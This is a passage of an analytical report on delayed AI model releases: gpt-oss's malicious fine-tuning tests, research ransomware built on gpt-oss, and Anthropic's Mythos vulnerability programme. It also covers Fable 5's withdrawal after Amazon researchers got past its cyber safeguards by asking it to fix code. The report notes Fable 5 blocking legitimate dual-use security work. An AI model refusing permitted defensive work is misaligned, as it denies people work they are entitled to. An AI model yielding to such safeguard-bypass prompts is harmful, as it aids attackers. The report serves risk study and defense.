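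In its sixth urgent request, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it reached such decisions through a holistic process, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore check whether OpenAI had tried hard to make gpt-oss dangerous, but not how dangerous the model would have had to be for OpenAI to withhold it.

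METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text. OpenAI asked METR to delete a comparison of how the draft and the published paper covered those criteria, because it regarded drafts as confidential. METR wrote that the approval process did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and declined three that the reviewers had marked urgent. One of those three was to measure what an attacker could do by using a hosted model for whatever it would answer and gpt-oss for whatever it refused. OpenAI replied that hosted models rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the test would reveal little. That is a fair account of the test, but it also means that OpenAI's questions could not measure one of the likelier ways of misusing an open model.

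### Marginal risk

OpenAI defended the release with two arguments. One was that the altered model was below High, which concerns its absolute level of danger. The other was that similar open models already existed, which concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do.

Marginal risk is sensible to consider, because if an attacker can download an equally useful model today, withholding another one stops nobody and deprives honest users. The students who copied GPT-2 reasoned in much the same way, as did OpenAI when it released the 355-million-parameter version. There is some evidence that attackers have substitutes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a large covert operation against critics of the Chinese government that used locally run models, "especially Chinese ones".

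But small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose the best open model scores 45 on a scale of danger, no model should score above 60, and four companies in turn publish models that each score four points higher than the last. Each company can accurately report a marginal risk of four points, but the fourth model scores 61. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers periodically check whether the accumulated change should alter their threshold for release.

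The comparison also depends on when a developer makes it. SecureBio had compared the altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open model available, and found the altered version a few points ahead. By August, OpenAI could add Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which it judged competitive with the altered version on biology. The delay made the release easier to defend, but partly because two other companies had released more capable models in the meantime, which made nobody safer.

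Wallace and colleagues concede that a benchmark score also leaves out things that matter to an attacker, including how cheap a model is to run, how easy it is to fine-tune and how often it invents facts. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should also set a lower danger threshold for open weights than for hosted models, because they cannot monitor use after release. OpenAI used the same High threshold for both. Testing the altered model covers part of the difference, since it measures what an attacker can add, but it does not make up for the lost monitoring.

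### What the delay was worth

The fine-tuning study had to come before release, unlike the survey of GPT-2's credibility or the work on DALL-E 2's filters, because a finding that anyone could cheaply fine-tune gpt-oss to give advice on weapons would have been of little use once the weights were public. But most of the study did not need the extra 24 days.

The study supported releasing gpt-oss, and OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision. It is hard to say whether the study could have led OpenAI to withhold the models, because the company kept its thresholds private. When *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, its abstract no longer mentioned the decision and instead called the net new harm from the release "limited".

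Defenders received almost nothing during the delay. Early access went to people assessing the method or the model. OpenAI gave no advance help to companies that sell synthetic DNA, to hospitals or to the maintainers of vulnerable software. It would presumably answer that it had found no severe new threat that they needed to prepare for, which is consistent with its results. After release, defenders had the weights like everyone else, and open weights can be valuable to them. In 2026 Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a breach after the safeguards on US models blocked its requests.

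For defenders, the most useful part of the paper was Wallace and colleagues' forecast that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. They gave no date, but called for investment in making society more resilient. The warning was not addressed to anyone in particular, and it could have been issued without delaying gpt-oss.

Judging by OpenAI's own comparisons, the delay probably made very little difference to the world's overall biological risk in the summer of 2025. The public could already download models about as capable as gpt-oss, and two more came out while OpenAI waited. There is less evidence about marginal risk in cybersecurity, because OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, but no model it tried could complete the simulated attacks. The best argument for the delay is that the release was irreversible and OpenAI wanted to check again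 first. Three weeks is a short delay for such a check, which found no reason to stop the release.

### PromptLock and the search for misuse

Within weeks of the release, the security company ESET announced what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment), which it named PromptLock. According to ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware*, PromptLock ran gpt-oss-20b on a local machine and used it to write the scripts that searched files, copied selected data and encrypted it.

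Two days later ESET learned that PromptLock came from New York University, where Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack (NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*). They had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, without clearly labelling it as research. The program did not work outside the laboratory (iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*).

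PromptLock shows a gap in OpenAI's tests, though it is not evidence of crime. The tests concentrated on the larger gpt-oss-120b and on catastrophic harm, but a model well below High can still be useful to a criminal. Raz's team used the smaller version, with prompts written into the program, for a kind of crime that hospitals and small businesses already suffer from.

Confirmed criminal use of gpt-oss is hard to find in public reports, but this is weak evidence that such use is rare because, as with GPT-2, OpenAI cannot see what people do with the downloaded weights. The company learned about the Chinese operation's locally run models only because someone involved had also described the work to an OpenAI model, in conversations that staff could read.

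### Other developers in 2026

Outsiders quickly took up this kind of testing. In November 2025, Black, Hanke and colleagues, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, used adversarial fine-tuning, which is much the same method, to test the safeguards of an open model trained on genetic sequences. In a joint framework from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, Tse and colleagues call such worst-case tests "a necessary step" before an open release.

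Practice among developers is more mixed. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough for a home computer. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, Meta ran biology and chemistry benchmarks, and Google's similar-sized Gemma 4 scored higher on some of them. Meta did not test the model's cyber risk separately for the rating, but inferred it from the rating of a stronger Meta model. That is reasonable for a weaker model if the stronger one's rating accounts for what attackers could add.

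Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, came closer to repeating the gpt-oss delay. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A year earlier, OpenAI had found that gpt-oss could not complete a simple simulated attack without help. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

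Unlike OpenAI, Z.ai gave defenders something to use. Selected security partners got the model in controlled settings before the public could download it, and maintainers of open-source software could ask Z.ai to scan their code with a GLM model. It also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 projects, though it must have found many of them before the two weeks began. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the interval as a safety evaluation with those partners. It is unclear whether Z.ai also tried malicious fine-tuning.

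Two weeks is very little lead time for defenders. A maintainer who received a report on the first day would have had 14 days to write, test and distribute a fix, instead of the customary 90. Anthropic's tests suggest that the safeguards Z.ai added gave little protection once the weights were public.

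## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, from April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic had built it as a general-purpose model, and it was the company's best so far at coding. Anthropic said the hacking skill came from this coding ability, because a model that can understand and change complicated software can also find its flaws.

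With Project Glasswing, Anthropic wanted to use the delay in releasing Claude Mythos Preview to repair other people's software before attackers had a model as good. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August, but only for two weeks. OpenAI had used its earlier delays mostly to study or improve the models it was holding back.

### Who got the model

Anthropic named eleven partners at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

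The choice of partners makes sense because a flaw in a major operating system or cloud service affects enormous numbers of people, and the companies that make those products employ engineers who can fix it. But the partners were also among the best-defended organisations in the world. A hospital or a water company could benefit only by installing the products the partners had repaired.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, this time including power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it got the model, so their engineers started work after the announcement. In that announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably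 need tools like this. It had about 200 partners, a fraction of 1% of that number.

Even an invited defender could wait a long time. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he recounts accepting an offer of access that came through the Linux Foundation and signing a contract. Weeks passed before someone else who had the model ran it on curl's code for him. He received the report on 6 May, a month after the launch.

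### From a suspected flaw to a repaired one

Anthropic itself also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Finding a suspected flaw protects no one until several other people have acted on it, and on 22 May Anthropic published counts for most stages of that process.

By then, the model had produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two of four severity grades.

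Six outside security firms then tried to reproduce the flaws and reassessed their severity. They had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 serious candidates, with Anthropic's own staff doing a small number. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and serious. The model overrated a flaw's severity more often than it reported a flaw that didn't exist. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 candidates and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is right only if the same share of the unchecked candidates are real and serious.

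Once a checker had confirmed a flaw, Anthropic or the firm looked for an existing fix and wrote privately to the maintainers. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws and had another 827 waiting to go out. Some maintainers asked for reports without the check, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of those, mostly on less serious bugs. Coopersmith (2026) copied that day's total of 1,596 reports to 281 projects into *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list. About 70% of the reports had therefore gone out without a human check.

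Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still well within the customary 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to use Claude to look for those patches and probably missed a few. Maintainers were also overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that early average could include only flaws that had already been patched.

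Nobody has counted the last stage, in which users install the patch. Anthropic acknowledges that a patch may not be widely installed.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of these totals. It covers flaws of every severity, so its numbers are larger than those for serious flaws alone. The table compares the first edition with the one for 2 November. The May count of confirmed flaws comes from The Hacker News (2026).

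| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No count | No count |

Over those 164 days the totals rose by about 91 candidates, 21 reports and 3 patches a day. By November maintainers had 4,458 reports with no known patch, which would take nearly four years to clear at about that rate of patching. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports need no patch and some patches go unnoticed. Even so, finding flaws faster would not have helped these projects.

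The November figures also show a backlog that checking alone would not clear. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports through them. Some of the other confirmed flaws were duplicates, and Anthropic may have reported some directly. It says many others are real but unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them.

### What the partners fixed

The partners searched their own code, so their results are counted separately. Anthropic reported that after a month most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and that together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

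Press accounts combined two separate counts. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported 10,000 flaws across 1,000 open-source projects and said only 97 of the flaws had patches. The 10,000 flaws were in the partners' software and the 97 patches were in open-source projects, so the comparison implied a repair rate far lower than any that had been measured.

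The partners' repair rate is unknown because Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 they had fixed, and companies rarely publish such figures about private code. Still, Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are the partners' own claims, relayed by Anthropic, and three of the partners also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

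The partners had a big advantage over the volunteers because the people who found a flaw worked for the organisation that could repair it. For example, Anthropic reports that in the three weeks after it launched Claude Security, a tool for companies to scan their own code, people used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times the 629 that maintainers had patched through the open-source programme by November. The comparison is rough, since nobody outside checked the 2,100 or graded their severity. But Claude Security ran at that time on Claude Opus 4.7, which any paying customer could already use, so the restricted model did not produce this result.

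### VulnCheck's count

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and who is exploiting them, has followed Project Glasswing since April and become steadily less impressed. On 9 November, its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made 7,349 of its 37,966 findings public (19.4%) and marked 217 as fixed (0.57%). The percentages are calculated correctly, but neither measures quite what it seems to.

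The figure of 7,349 counts entries in a ledger that Anthropic publishes beside the dashboard. Each entry covers a flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and includes a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but if Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company did not alter the text. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainer, the entry shows only the hash and a date. Afterward, it also shows a status and a severity. Readers learn which program is affected only when the disclosure window closes. Anthropic has publicly described far fewer than 7,349 flaws.

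The 217 is also from the ledger, whereas the dashboard's 629 counts every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a patch. Anthropic has not explained the gap. Most likely, maintainers have patched many flaws whose disclosure windows are still open, so the ledger would not yet show them as fixed. The two counts also differed in September, when the ledger had 202 fixes and the dashboard had 421. Patrick Garrity, who does VulnCheck's tracking, wondered in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) whether Anthropic had produced the ledger partly with AI and reviewed it too little. Both explanations could be true.

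VulnCheck's harshest finding, that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between September and November, depends on the source used. The dashboard shows an increase of 208.

| Count | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger entries marked fixed, 2 November | 217 | Open-source flaws that Anthropic reported |
| Patched, on the dashboard, 2 November | 629 | The same programme, counted more broadly |
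| Public vulnerability records VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, 9 November | 442 | Any published flaw it could trace to the company |
| Firefox 150 | 271 | Mozilla's own browser |
| Claude Security, first three weeks | Over 2,100 | Customers' own code, with a public model |

No row includes all the others, and nobody has a total for Glasswing as a whole.

Dividing fixes by 37,966 is also misleading because outside reviewers had not looked at about 31,600 of those candidates, and maintainers can't patch flaws that nobody has reported. Separate rates for each stage are more informative. Anthropic had reported 13% of its candidates, and maintainers had patched 12% of those reports. Even so, that is a poor result after seven months, and VulnCheck's main complaint, that discovery has run far ahead of repair, still holds.

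VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Anthropic had been reporting the same bug more than once, and its report totals fell when it removed the repeats. In October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026), but in November the dashboard showed 3,225. If the two figures count the same thing, about a third of the October reports were repeats or mistakes. Garrity took the duplicates as proof of his earlier warning that other people would find the same flaws first if Anthropic held back its findings. The duplicates don't show that, but it did happen in some cases, since in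 September he counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic wrote to them.

None of this lowers Anthropic's "true positive rate", which rose to 94.2%. The rate is the share of reviewed findings that describe a real bug, including known bugs and ones the maintainer will never fix. It is fair evidence that the models don't make things up, but it is little help in judging whether a report was worth a volunteer's time. Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more useful for that. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had graded, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

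### What it was like to receive the reports

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to slow down. The best-documented case is curl, because Stenberg writes about almost everything that happens to the project.

The Mythos report of 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After some hours of review, Daniel Stenberg's curl team decided that three were false alarms, describing behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about. Of the other two, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also clearly described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any errors. Stenberg was glad to have it but concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing". He acknowledged that curl was only one program, and an exceptionally well-examined one.

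In July, curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month to recover, and several other projects did the same. On 26 October, curl began requiring people to file flaws of low or medium severity in public. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts around it, Stenberg described a team at the limit of what it could manage. He admits that publishing a flaw before it is fixed gives attackers slightly longer to use it, but he hoped that more people would then help with the work. The reports come from all over the world, and Anthropic's are a small part of them. But the effect on curl was the opposite of what a defender lead is meant to achieve, because the number of reports led a careful project to make some flaws public before fixing them.

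Stenberg no longer regards the reports as junk. Invented vulnerabilities were a serious problem in earlier years but had practically stopped by spring 2026. The problem now is the large number of accurate reports about things that hardly matter, such as a combination of options that no real program would use.

The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, found a way to reduce that problem by having people describe the software before scanning it. In these descriptions, 75 of its project committees wrote down which parts of their software mattered, what it was supposed to protect against and which risks they had already decided to accept. In August the foundation ran Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, over 230 repositories in three days. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports few false alarms, and scans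 that had such a description cost about a fifth less than those without one. Each finding came with a draft patch, but the fixing had only begun. The account is a friendly one, since the foundation thanks Anthropic for donating the computing, and it gives no counts. Still, it shows how much the results depended on work that people did before the model ran.

### Sending reports without checking them

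By 8 October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and checked about 6,000. That day it stopped trying to check every finding and launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans the code of open-source projects that sign up and emails the findings to their maintainers without human review.

For unreviewed findings, the 90-day deadline starts only if Anthropic later confirms the flaw through its usual process. Maintainers can also give the scanner guidance on what to test and how to grade severity, much as Apache did.

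Before the launch, professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but already known or duplicates, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption software protects much of the web, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those he got from people and sometimes better. He especially liked those with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them at once.

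curl's experience was quite different. It enrolled in late October, and on 5 November one email arrived disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. The team accepted five of them, all of low severity. It judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team had recently raised its own standard for calling something a vulnerability, which accounts for part of the difference. The two tests also covered different things, since the 97 findings were all ones that the scanner considered serious, while it had graded 44 of curl's 45 as low. Stenberg was thinking about leaving the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

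But an earlier run of the same scanner had found one of the worst flaws in curl for years. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it on 15 September. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed, and a malicious server could in theory exploit it to run its own code on the user's machine. curl's team confirmed it within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. Stenberg thought a successful attack very unlikely because it required so many conditions to be met. The May scan had found no memory errors in curl, so either the model had missed this one or the developers had introduced it since.

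This is the strongest case for the programme that an outsider has described in detail. A private report gave a competent team four weeks to repair a dangerous flaw in software that is installed almost everywhere, but this depended on the team having time to read its mail. Anthropic says OSS Scanner is for projects that already keep up with their serious reports, which leaves out the struggling projects that perhaps most need help. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a fund for those projects, announced in August, that offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers find and patch flaws. The credits pay for model use but not for maintainers' wages.

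### How long was the lead?

The length of the defender lead depends on which model counts as comparable to Mythos Preview.

The best evidence of the model's hacking ability comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up from earlier models. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles and was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulated network had no security staff or monitoring, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

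On 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. It completed the same simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the expert puzzles, and The Decoder reported that the two were on a par. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and also a second one, "Cooling Tower", that no model had solved before. That suggests Anthropic regained a lead, but with only ten attempts each, two equally good models would show a gap as large as 6 against 3 by chance more than a third of the time.

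OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 and could block requests, so a hacker could not necessarily get the same results from it as AISI. The release of a comparable open-weight model marks the end of the lead more clearly. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published at the end of August, may be that model. However, its high score was for finding known flaws, only one of the skills AISI measured, so it may have been weaker than Mythos Preview at carrying out a complete attack.

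| Defenders | Earliest start | Days before GPT-5.5 | Days before GLM-5.3's weights (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | 7 April | 16 | 143 |
| curl | 6 May | −13 | 114 |
| Partners added in June | 2 June | −40 | 87 |

A negative number means the public had GPT-5.5 first. On the stricter measure, only the launch partners had any lead, about two weeks, which was the average time a maintainer needed for a single serious patch. On the looser measure, the lead was nearly five months, which is a useful amount of time. Around the end of that period, maintainers had patched about 421 of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

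On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. That may prove right for many companies, but one had already released a model 40 days earlier that was roughly as good in AISI's tests.

Anthropic ended the delay later in June by releasing Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, though the US government soon had it taken offline for a time. In both May and June, the company had written that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Fable 5 blocked "dual-use" cyber work, meaning requests that could serve either an attacker or a defender. This was practical because a classifier that must tell the two apart will often get it wrong, and blocking both is much easier. But it also meant that the model would not help ordinary defenders with a good deal of legitimate security work.

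In August Anthropic gave defenders another way to use its models by letting business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security. Customers see a list of flaws in their own code and suggested patches, but can't give the model instructions. Meanwhile, OpenAI was limiting its strongest cyber tools to approved users. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview behind a similar interface in April, it might have reached thousands of defenders during the weeks when the lead was longest. It may not have been able to, since the company says it spent the intervening time working on the safeguards.

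### What public models found anyway

Much of the vulnerability finding did not need a restricted model. In February, two months before Glasswing, Anthropic said that the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source code. In the eight to ten months before curl's Mythos scan, other companies' AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was better than the tools he already had, though he noted that the first tools had the easiest bugs to find. By autumn his team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl for 2026, one of them from the May Mythos report.

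Mozilla's results are the main evidence on the other side. Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The two searches were months apart, and its engineers must have become better at using such tools in between. The change of model may therefore not explain the whole difference, but it very likely explains some of it.

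The results for curl and Firefox may differ because Firefox has more flaws left for a stronger model to find. curl has about 176,000 lines of code, which people and machines have checked for decades. A browser is far larger and must run untrusted programs from every website.

It is also possible that Mythos Preview's real advantage was in exploiting flaws. Anthropic concedes that generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting them. Mythos Preview scored highest on two new tests of exploit writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both developed with Anthropic's support. XBOW, a company that automates security testing, independently called it a significant step up over all existing models at attacking websites. If its advantage was in exploiting flaws, withholding it was reasonable, because attackers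 gain more from exploits than defenders do. That would also make the model less essential to Glasswing. A working exploit helps maintainers verify a report faster, as Arapov said, but they mainly lacked people.

The dashboard combines Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 629 patches are due to the restricted model.

### Exploitation and misuse

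VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%. One is a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that lets a stranger read a website's database. VulnCheck did not say whether the attacks came before or after the patches. An attack before the patch would mean that somebody had found the flaw independently or that information about it had leaked, while an attack afterwards would mean that users had been slow to update.

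Garrity takes the low number as a sign that the danger was overstated, but it would be just as low if private reporting had worked and maintainers had fixed the flaws before anyone else found them. The number also covers only published flaws. Attackers may be using some of the thousands of unpatched flaws that Anthropic has reported, and neither VulnCheck nor Anthropic could easily connect such an attack to an entry in the ledger.

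Restricted access carries the risk that an outsider gets in through a partner. By summer, about 200 organisations could use the model, each with its own employees and contractors. A stolen login would have been less serious than the leak of Stable Diffusion, because the partners never held the weights and Anthropic could cut off the account. But an intruder with a few days of access could still have collected a stock of working exploits. Anthropic's May and June updates describe what partners found and give the security requirements for joining only in general terms. They include no figures for unauthorised logins or for requests that looked like attacks.

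## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: delays asked for or ordered by the US government, June and July 2026

Until June 2026, developers decided for themselves how long to hold a model back. That month, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off their foreign users. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a few organisations before releasing it to the public. Since Mythos Preview, many people had feared that attackers would use such models against computer networks.

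| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on testing advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | About 100 US organisations may use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations |
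| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### The executive order

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary way of testing models before release. The agencies are to measure a model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part can ask whether its model counts, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

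Developers that join give the government access to the model, under confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, while the order requires nothing of those that stay out. It does not mention weights, training data or the company's own test results. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but do not have to publish them. Because the tests are classified, outsiders may never learn how a model performed.

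The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners then have the model to themselves. A company that followed the process could therefore hold a model back for much longer than a month.

Industry had fought over the length of the review. Trump planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days for the review, and some industry officials wanted 14 (BGR 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*). Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the May and signed versions nearly identical, so the companies' main gain was probably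 the shorter review.

The agencies had until 1 August to produce the framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The deadline fell three weeks after GPT-5.6's public release. In June there was no agreed procedure, and officials and companies improvised one.

### Fable 5 is withdrawn

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted Project Glasswing partners. When Fable 5's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards. Its staff, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to bypass them. None found a universal jailbreak, one that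 unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). This applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export wherever that person is. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known US use of export controls of this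 kind.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It objected to recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, and argued that no leading company could release a new model if the government applied that standard to everyone. Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process, but thought this order met none of those conditions.

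### What Amazon found

The government had acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and a seller of Anthropic's models. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked routine defensive work and none of Mythos 5's special abilities. It also wrote on 12 June that it had received no reports of a jailbreak that led to harm,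 though the model had been public for only three days.

Anthropic ran these tests of the report itself, the report embarrassed it, and its post summarises the report without reproducing it. But Amazon or the government could easily check the claim, and Amazon worked with Anthropic on the review.

The government still had reason to worry. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, which Anthropic says exceed those of every other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic had released the model only days after writing that nobody had strong enough safeguards for it, and by the third day Amazon had a way past some of its filters. An official who did not know how far the technique could be extended might reasonably have wanted a pause to investigate.

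By the end of June, Anthropic was drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score four things: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique scores low on the first measure. It would probably score high on the last, since asking a model to fix code is one of the first things a programmer would try. Officials who cared mostly about how quickly a jailbreak could spread would have seen a more serious problem than Anthropic did.

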